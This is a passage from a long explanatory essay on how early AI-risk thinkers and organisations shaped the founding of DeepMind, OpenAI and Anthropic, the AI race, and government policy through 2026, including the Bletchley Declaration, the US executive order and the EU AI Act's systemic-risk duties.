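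The link is easier to document for Altman. In early 2015 he wrote two blog posts, which a LessWrong user reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also explained the danger much as Bostrom did, as a machine that wipes people out through indifference rather than malice.

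Altman asked for a new government agency to monitor companies' progress. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, the law could require developers to work on computers with no network connection and to have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. Muehlhauser was then running MIRI, so its influence on Altman did not come only through Bostrom's book.

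That May, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In the same email, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he argued that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" run through a nonprofit. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also been planning a public letter on regulation, but Altman now advised waiting until the new laboratory was under way.

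Personal hostility then made matters worse. At Musk's birthday party in July, Google co-founder Larry Page described a future in which different kinds of intelligence compete and the best one wins. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page accused him of favouring his own species. The two soon stopped speaking. In August, DeepMind's new ethics board held its first meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed a rival. According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby reports that Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best researchers together in a single careful project.

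OpenAI launched in December 2015 and immediately had to compete with DeepMind on pay. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In a later email, published by the industry correspondence archive Tech Emails, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis.

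At least one person warned OpenAI's founders at the time. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) likened OpenAI's plan to share its technology widely to sending every household instructions for a cheap nuclear bomb so that no single country could monopolise the weapon. Somebody forwarded the essay to Musk in January 2016. Musk agreed with Sutskever's reply that OpenAI should share everything for now, because this helped with recruitment, but become less open as it got closer to building AI.

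Readers still disagree about how much ideas mattered. In the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, one reader argued that powerful people in such situations improvise and never seriously discuss the consequences. Another thought this was overstated and pointed out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*. The emails fit both views, since the two men used arguments about superintelligence to explain why OpenAI should exist but spent much more time on rivals, money and staff.

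Musk now accepts much of the charge. In July 2026 he told The Economist that founding OpenAI had unintentionally accelerated the AI race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He had given OpenAI about $38 million and later sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. That May, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The trial produced useful documents and testimony, but no ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned that mission.

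### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. Metz and colleagues report that he thought a $1 billion investment from Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial, and that he and others asked the board to remove Altman. When this failed, about 15 people left and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was why he left. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Both accounts involve a loss of confidence in OpenAI's leaders.

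Anthropic had close ties to effective altruism. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy, and his sister and co-founder Daniela is married to Karnofsky. Tallinn led the company's first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in 2022. Daniela Amodei has since said that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism". People from the movement no longer provide most of the company's money. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion and Google another $2 billion.

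Of the three companies, Anthropic owes its existence most clearly to the circle around the early organisations. Its founders believed they had to build frontier models themselves to study the dangers and influence other developers, whereas MIRI had wanted to find a solution before anyone built such systems.

### Would AI have advanced as fast without the warnings?

According to the argument that the warnings sped up AI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky persuaded some rich and talented people that AGI was possible and that whoever built it first might decide humanity's future. People who believe this want someone trustworthy to build it first, and ambitious people tend to trust themselves. They start a company, existing developers hurry to stay ahead, and everybody has less time for safety. OpenAI's founding added a team and a good deal of enmity, both of which usually raise the risk in Armstrong and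 colleagues' race model.

The idea that AGI is possible and would be decisive is an idea hazard by Bostrom's own classification. He and Yudkowsky did not advise anyone to race to build AGI, but they could not control what readers did with their conclusions.

Events in late 2022 support the argument. In October, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that it release a small language model before a rival did. In an email that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that one advantage was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby found that it hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Google then rushed out its own chatbot, and Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Anthropic's caution had not helped much, since its existence was enough to make OpenAI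 hurry.

Safety research also made chatbots more useful. Christiano and his colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a step towards controlling advanced AI. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. The method helped turn a text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted.

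But the warnings did little to produce the underlying technology. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, and his team trained its 2012 network on chips made for video games. The companies that bid for the team wanted better products and could see that AI was valuable without Bostrom telling them. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it the next year to train the first GPT model on a handful of chips, and *Transformer* notes that a university laboratory could have afforded to do the same.

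The early organisations also had very little money. In August 2015, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Google had paid 650 times that amount for DeepMind. Microsoft, Meta and other companies whose leaders dismissed the fear of extinction also invested heavily in AI.

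This makes it very likely that somebody would have built powerful language models, but not that they would have done so by 2022. Google had the transformer and plenty of chips, but it did not offer the public a chatbot until competition from OpenAI pushed it to. DeepMind was slow to see how much language models would improve with size. OpenAI committed to larger models early, and ChatGPT's success attracted much of the capital that later paid for even larger ones. Without OpenAI, these developments might well have come several years later.

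Any such delay would have shrunk over time. If the price of computation halves every two years, a company that starts four years late can train the same model for a quarter of the cost, and so can catch up faster. A head start of several years in 2022 might then bring superintelligence forward by much less than that.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong review disputes this, because the quarrels that split the field had nothing to do with competition between countries, and because hostile states have cooperated on nuclear weapons. Nuclear treaties show that restraint is possible, but they followed years of diplomacy by governments that already feared the bomb. No government feared AI in the same way in 2015. The warnings probably brought the race forward by a few years and determined who some of the competitors were, but some kind of race would most likely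 have begun anyway.

### Did worried founders make their companies safer?

The founders' main defence is that somebody was going to build AGI, so it should be someone careful. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the dangers of AI, not to stop or pause its development.

Whether this works depends on how much the careful company makes everyone else hurry. Suppose the existing developers would run a 30% risk of disaster, while a careful newcomer would run a 10% risk and have a one-in-four chance of building AGI first. If the newcomer's arrival adds 10 percentage points to every developer's risk, including its own, the overall risk rises from 30% to 35% (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40%). If it adds only 2 points, the overall risk falls to 27%. The newcomer lowers the overall risk if it adds less than 5 points. Nobody knows the real numbers,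 and a founder who wants to build AGI is strongly tempted to underestimate the added risk.

The founders have real evidence on their side. Legg leads DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, and all three companies have published research on problems that most academics once ignored. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to stronger safeguards as its models reached set levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. Companies with no interest in catastrophic risk would probably not have written such policies so early. In September 2026 Musk and Altman also publicly backed a call from Amodei to slow AI development (Ingham, 2026, *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*).

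Critics reply that concern about safety has made the race look respectable. Transformer describes a kind of "safety-washing" in which executives warn of catastrophe, present themselves as the good guys, and conclude that they must build the technology before the bad guys do. A safety mission also helps companies recruit. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind's job offers lacked "do the right thing" on their side. Researchers who would have refused to work for an ordinary technology company could join OpenAI or Anthropic with a clear conscience, and some of them made those companies' models much more capable.

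The founders' attempts to bind their own companies have a poor record. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing* credits Mallaby with showing that every such attempt failed, including OpenAI's nonprofit board. In 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons, although DeepMind's founders had made a ban on military use a condition of selling the company to Google. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

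OpenAI's board did use its power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and he was back within five days. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, gave an example of the problem in sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit. She said Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Worried founders had created that safety board, but it could stop a release only if the chief executive respected its authority.

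## What did governments hear from them before 2023, and what did they do?

In early 2015, Sam Altman publicly asked for a government regulator, which could have checked the AI companies where their own boards failed. MIRI considered AI more dangerous than almost anyone else did, but for most of its history it did not ask governments to restrain AI. Other organisations in the same circle approached officials more often, usually with modest requests. By the end of 2022, no government had imposed a binding duty on AI companies out of fear of superintelligence.

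### Why MIRI kept its distance

Yudkowsky doubted from the start that lawmakers could help. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he predicted that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, the rules would be "completely unworkable". *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) quoted this passage and called the Singularity Institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would make a safe outcome more likely, saying that no supporter of regulation had ever done so. Hibbard (2003) admitted in an emailed reply that he did not know exactly how to regulate AI, but he wanted regulation because he thought unsafe AI was very likely without it.

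Yudkowsky's test was fair, but Hibbard's failure to pass it by email did not show that a workable rule was impossible. A compute threshold would have been hard to think of in 2003, when few people expected AI's abilities to depend so heavily on computation.

Yudkowsky was also wary of politics in general. In a 2007 blog post, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", he warned that people reason badly about political subjects because they treat arguments as soldiers, defending those on their own side and attacking those on the other. This view would have given him good reason not to want AI risk to become a party issue, although MIRI's own policy statements focused more on races to develop AI.

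In 2013 MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well governments had handled comparable problems. According to MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), a good comparison would share six features with AGI:

1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has little experience of it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
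5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit everyone.

Climate change was a poor match for AI, because most of the harm falls on poor people in poor countries rather than on policymakers. The 2008 financial crisis was a better match, because it hurt many powerful people, and they still failed to prevent it. Officials had ignored a warning about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant" challenge to the view that governments would deal successfully with AI. The quick international response to chemicals that damage the ozone layer was a possible counterexample, but Sinick had read only the first 100 pages of one book about it. MIRI drew no confident conclusion from these cases.

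When effective altruists asked which work on existential risk was most neglected, Soares (2015) answered "Policy work / international coordination" in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*. But MIRI was also tiny, with only three researchers and a fourth due to start that August. Soares saw two ways for humanity to survive: solving alignment in time, or a very large amount of global coordination. He found the technical route slightly more promising but strongly supported anyone who tried the other.

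In October 2016, MIRI (2016) estimated that it spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach, much of it to other AI researchers. When asked whether it would try to get a successful alignment method passed into law, MIRI replied that a law requiring every AGI to be built in a certain way did not seem feasible. It expected the leading AI teams to adopt any method that clearly worked, because it considered most of them "fairly safety-conscious".

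Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that most people working on AI safety thought only research was useful for now, and that even outreach to elites should wait. One reason was that nobody had worked out what to ask governments for, partly because the field's own priorities meant that very few people had tried.

MIRI had some contact with officials. It attended a White House workshop in 2016, and it reported that its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, moderated a workshop on ethical guidelines for the engineering association IEEE the next year. But in 2024, MIRI listed its main priorities from 2006 to 2020 as community building, mathematics and engineering. Policy became a top priority only after 2020.

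### A briefing at the United Nations

On 7 October 2015, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark briefed diplomats at the UN headquarters in New York. Georgia's UN mission organised the event with UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) reports an audience of 130 people from more than 65 countries. The event was mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and materials, and AI was added to the programme.

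Nick Bostrom told a UN meeting that all the really big existential risks came from human activity. He argued that people had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but that this century would bring entirely new dangers, mostly from future technologies (Oxford Martin School, *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting*, 2015).

UNICRI was more worried about terrorists, who might use autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*, its adviser Beridze (2016) illustrated the risk with the case of a drone that landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office in April 2015, carrying radioactive material. One of his slides was titled "An Existential Risk?", but most of the presentation was about drones, the uses of AI in development, and UNICRI's own work.

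That work included a new programme on AI and robotics, a centre in The Hague and training for journalists. It meets the second level of policy uptake because it created an institution, though a small one with no power over developers. The briefing probably did not cause the programme, because UNICRI was already describing it as new at the time. Bostrom and Tegmark may have helped it attract attention.

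### The White House asks for advice

In the summer of 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on AI, including its safety and control. It received 161 responses.

In its reply, MIRI restated its concern about machines that pursue a wrong goal "all too well", and dismissed the Hollywood idea of machines becoming conscious and rebelling. It compared a wrong goal to a badly designed tax code, which people exploit even though they have some common sense and goodwill. It asked for research on how to specify goals, how to make systems pursue them reliably, and how to limit the damage if the designers made a mistake.

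MIRI also warned of race dynamics and recommended incentives for developers to cooperate, perhaps through projects involving several countries and companies. But it advised "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and because AI could save lives in the near term.

The Future of Humanity Institute proposed four "shovel ready" research topics: scalable oversight, reward hacking, the shutdown problem, and inferring what people want from imperfect evidence. The Future of Life Institute asked for more funding for similar work. Huw Price of Cambridge recalled that I. J. Good had once valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had supposedly been worth £100 billion to the economy. That would make the machine worth £100 quadrillion, but Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could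 be negative.

Officials heard from many sceptics too. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects extracts from both sides. The main American society for AI research wrote that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's account of superintelligence, but it also called for urgent safety research. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued against interference by quoting the Future of Life Institute, which had written that the best way to win the race between technology and wisdom was to speed up wisdom, not to impede technology. One of the most alarmed replies came from a Boeing employee, who thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

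The government published its conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council summarised the idea of an intelligence explosion and acknowledged that it could end in human extinction, but concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". According to the covering letter, machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

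The council argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said a government should deal with current problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term ones. This argument fails if some useful precautions take decades to prepare or only make sense for very powerful AI. A treaty to prevent a race, for example, might meet both conditions. But the council's claim was nearly correct for the requests before it, because the early organisations had mostly asked for research and had not proposed a treaty or a licensing system.

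Although MIRI feared extinction from AI, it called the result "very promising" and found the recommendations on AGI reasonable. The council had recommended much of what MIRI wanted, including more long-term research and a mature field of AI safety engineering. It also cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom and described all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the White House's workshops.

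The council also wanted officials to watch for signs that AGI was approaching, and asked companies to tell the government when they were close to a milestone. One possible sign was a system trained to translate English into Spanish that could use what it had learned to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By 2023, a single language model could do all of these things.

Most of this is the first level of uptake, because the government discussed the idea and recommended further study. The request to companies was a weak example of the third level, voluntary action. An interagency subcommittee was supposed to track the milestones, but the White House had set it up that May to coordinate AI policy in general. President Obama left office three months after the report came out, so his officials had little time to do more.

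In an interview with Wired that autumn, Obama said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He saw some sense in benchmarks for general intelligence, which would let people see it coming over three or five decades and work out what to do. The council had noted that many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought the appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison, and suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public.

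### Asilomar and California's resolution

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had earlier agreed on rules for recombinant DNA. The participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were among the signatories.

Many of the principles covered familiar values such as privacy and transparency, but some came directly from the early organisations' research. Under these, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. People should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and place strict controls on any AI that can improve or copy itself. Superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. The principles did not specify who would enforce them, which probably made it easier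 for competing companies to sign.

On 30 August 2018, California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar Principles. The evidence of influence is unusually strong here because the resolution named the principles and supported them as guiding values for AI and public policy. But the resolution only expressed an opinion and required nothing of the companies in Silicon Valley, so it is also at the first level.

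The same legislature was willing to impose duties when a problem was already visible. In September 2018 the governor signed a law against using bots disguised as people to sell something or influence a vote. It took effect the next year.

### The European expert group

The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts in June 2018 to write ethical guidelines for AI. Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded two of the early organisations, was a member of the group, so the long-term view was directly represented. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was also a member.

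Metzinger gave his account in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert, had the job of proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and AI that people could no longer understand or control. The group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive message then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". By Metzinger's count, only four of the 52 members were ethicists, and he called the outcome "ethics washing".

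The draft guidelines of December 2018 called the disputed topics "critical concerns" instead, and the group admitted that it had not agreed on how serious they were. The final version, published in April 2019, contained a short paragraph on possible long-term concerns and recommended assessing them regularly. A footnote said that some people would include AGI and superintelligence among these concerns, but that many others considered them unrealistic.

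Metzinger complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks. He exaggerated slightly, but none of their seven main requirements dealt specifically with superintelligence. The requirements covered matters such as human oversight, privacy and discrimination, and were voluntary for companies. Europe had reached the third level of uptake on those subjects but was still at the first on superintelligence. Metzinger still thought they were the best AI guidelines in the world. Government scoring of citizens came up again later, when the EU AI Act banned it.

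### A think tank in Washington

Open Philanthropy tried a different approach by funding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in early 2019. CSET would answer officials' existing questions about AI and national security rather than ask them to accept an argument about extinction.

Its founding director, Jason Matheny, was well placed to do this. He had published a paper on human extinction in 2007 and worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, and later ran IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In 2017 he gave a talk called "Effective Altruism in Government" at a conference that MIRI said its staff attended.

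CSET studied topics such as China's AI plans, the movement of skilled workers and the supply chain for computer chips. It also explained alignment in plainer terms. In a 2021 report, its researchers Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner warned that existing AI technology could cause accidents when systems met unfamiliar conditions or pursued badly specified goals.

A private donor paid for the founding of CSET, so it was not a policy response by government, but some of CSET's staff did go on to work in government. Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021, as did Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow who worked on technology at the National Security Council. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CSET's researchers had earlier recommended controls on the equipment.

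These restrictions were binding and made it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models, so they rank near the top of the scale. But American officials justified them by citing the threat from China's military, and did not limit what American developers could build. CSET was also not the only influence, since the previous administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei. The early organisations had helped to fund expertise that governments would use, but they could not control how governments used it.

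### Britain names the risk

Before 2023, Britain came closest to accepting the early organisations' central concern. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. MIRI worked on this risk and described it in similar terms. The government promised to work with researchers and defence officials to understand how to prevent catastrophic risks, and to assess how much technical expertise it had.

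Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had already studied the problem for years. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, which Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute co-wrote. The report recommended that ministers prepare for extreme risks and bring more AI expertise into government. The timing and the similar recommendations suggest that these researchers and the think tank influenced the strategy, but do not prove that a particular report did.

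The strategy only mentioned the danger and promised to study it. Most of the document was about investment, skills and helping businesses adopt AI. Ten months later, the government published its plans for regulation, in which it told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones. Britain did not create an institution devoted to the danger until 2023.

### What governments were doing instead

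Most governments worried mainly about having too little AI. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, said in 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough of [it]". The National Science and Technology Council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, and argued for more. It hoped AI would make roads safer and reduce flight delays, which had cost the country an estimated $31.2 billion in 2007.

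Other countries soon announced their own strategies. Canada committed C$125 million in March 2017. That July, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2018 France promised €1.5 billion. In February 2019, President Trump ordered federal agencies to prioritise AI research and remove barriers to AI's use.

Officials did regulate and study harms, but mostly ones they could already see. In September 2016, the US Department of Transportation issued a 15-point safety assessment for makers of self-driving cars. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) examined how millions of Americans might lose their current livelihoods to automation. Discrimination was another concern. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt had described how a program that looks for false names might, without anyone intending it, learn to treat unusual names as false and so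 reject real people from a small ethnic group.

These problems suited existing institutions. A transport department already had engineers, legal powers and accident statistics, but no department was responsible for superintelligence, which had harmed no one. Most experts also told officials that it was decades away. Even people who took it seriously often asked governments for something more immediate. In August 2017, the founders of about 100 AI and robotics companies, including Hassabis and Musk, asked the UN to ban autonomous weapons (Kumar, 2017, *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*). At the end of 2022, governments were still discussing these weapons and had not agreed on a treaty.

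In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and called for government oversight (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*). Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, replied that he was surprised to hear someone propose regulations before anybody knew what they were dealing with. Ducey had welcomed Uber's self-driving cars to his state with very few rules. In March 2018 one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, and eight days later Ducey suspended Uber's tests.

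## Which of their ideas entered law and government after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anyone could then try a powerful language model. This made it harder to argue, as Doug Ducey had in 2017, that nobody yet knew what they were regulating. Over the next four years, lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York imposed binding duties on the companies that build frontier models. These laws mention models that escape human control.

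The early organisations had warned of this for two decades, but that does not prove that lawmakers got the idea from them.

### Evidence of influence, and a rival explanation

The best evidence of influence is a named person who worked for one of these organisations and then helped write a rule or took a government job. Shared wording is also useful if the phrase or number is unusual. Testimony, such as the statement MIRI gave the US Senate in late 2023, is weaker because officials listen to many people whose advice they ignore.

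The rival explanation is that ChatGPT and warnings from two famous scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, brought these ideas into law and government. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, was giving similar warnings. Officials could dismiss Yudkowsky as an eccentric, but Hinton and Bengio were much harder to dismiss because they had helped invent modern AI.

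Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues give this explanation some support in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). They searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, company staff 15 and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards the writers paid more attention to risk, but mainly to short-term problems. This fits a debate prompted by a new product better than one prompted by a theory about superintelligence.

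The two explanations overlap. Max Tegmark was one of the prominent academics in the Swedish debate, and his Future of Life Institute had published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause. Bengio had signed the institute's Asilomar Principles six years earlier. The release of ChatGPT can also explain why governments acted in 2023, but not what they wrote. The first version was known for making up facts, which would not have led its users to conclude that it might evade its developer's control.

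### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, the statement mentioned extinction, but it did not propose any policies to prevent it. People who disagreed about policy could therefore sign it, including the heads of competing companies.

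That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the sentence word for word to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She then proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the one that advises governments on climate change. She also praised the planned AI Act as "pro-innovation" and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers. Her speech shows very clearly that the statement reached a powerful politician, but a quotation in a speech is only the first level of policy uptake.

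### Bletchley and the safety institutes

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023, and announced a summit on AI safety eight days after the extinction statement. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The guests included the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as well as critics who wanted more attention to present harms.

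The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes. Alignment had been a specialist term ten years earlier. The declaration did not commit any country to a particular rule.

Britain also turned a taskforce it had set up that spring into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. The institutes were the second level of uptake, and their staffing is good evidence of influence. Jade Leung, an early member of GovAI, became the British institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's workshops as a student, became head of AI safety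 at the American institute in 2024. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%.

The institutes could not force a company to hand over a model. In 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but only because Anthropic let them. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still works on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners.

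At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do if a model developed them. Part of the idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that grew out of a research centre Christiano had founded. Anthropic had adopted the first such policy eight months earlier, in September 2023. California later made publishing a framework a legal duty.

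### The American executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Most of it dealt with matters such as discrimination, privacy and jobs. One part used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies report to the government if they were training a very powerful model. They had to describe the training, say how they protected the finished model from theft, and share the results of safety tests.

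The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with a trillion values and 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, so the company would not have to report it. With 17 trillion fragments it would take slightly more than 10^26, and the duty would apply. No known model was that large when Biden signed the order.

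In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors, several from AI companies, published a proposal for regulating frontier AI. They suggested defining the most dangerous models by training computation and gave 10^26 operations as an example. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure that October. Ben Buchanan, who had worked at CSET, was the White House's adviser on AI when officials wrote the order. The order's definition of a dangerous model also covered models that could escape human oversight through deception, a worry that came much more from Bostrom and Yudkowsky than from ordinary technology policy.

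Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was by then running the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. The head of a think tank has reason to overstate its importance, but the remark is more credible because he made it to his own staff just before the order appeared.

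Other things also influenced Biden. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that while at Camp David the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him more to worry about. Biden had also seen fake AI-generated images of himself.

The order reached the fourth level of uptake because it made reporting compulsory. It did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

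### The European Union's systemic-risk duties

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use. Software that screened job applicants, for example, would face strict rules. A model without a fixed use could largely avoid them, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied in Brussels to close this gap. EU governments were discussing duties for general-purpose AI by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, so the release cannot explain why these discussions began. It is a better explanation for how they ended, because it made general-purpose models one of the main subjects of the negotiations. Legislators agreed on the final rules in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation.

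The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer must notify the Commission and then do four things:

1. Test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
2. Assess and reduce any systemic risks.
3. Report serious incidents.
4. Protect the model against theft and tampering.

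An introductory passage of the Act describes what these risks might be. It repeats the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment word for word, and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Such passages do not create duties, but they help courts and officials interpret the parts of the Act that do.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Anderljung, of GovAI, was vice-chair of another. MIRI took part in the working groups in 2024 and 2025, hoping to make the rules more relevant to misaligned AI. It was one of about a thousand participants, so the code's section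 on loss of control is better evidence of Bengio's and GovAI's influence than of MIRI's.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties.

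### California's veto and the law that followed

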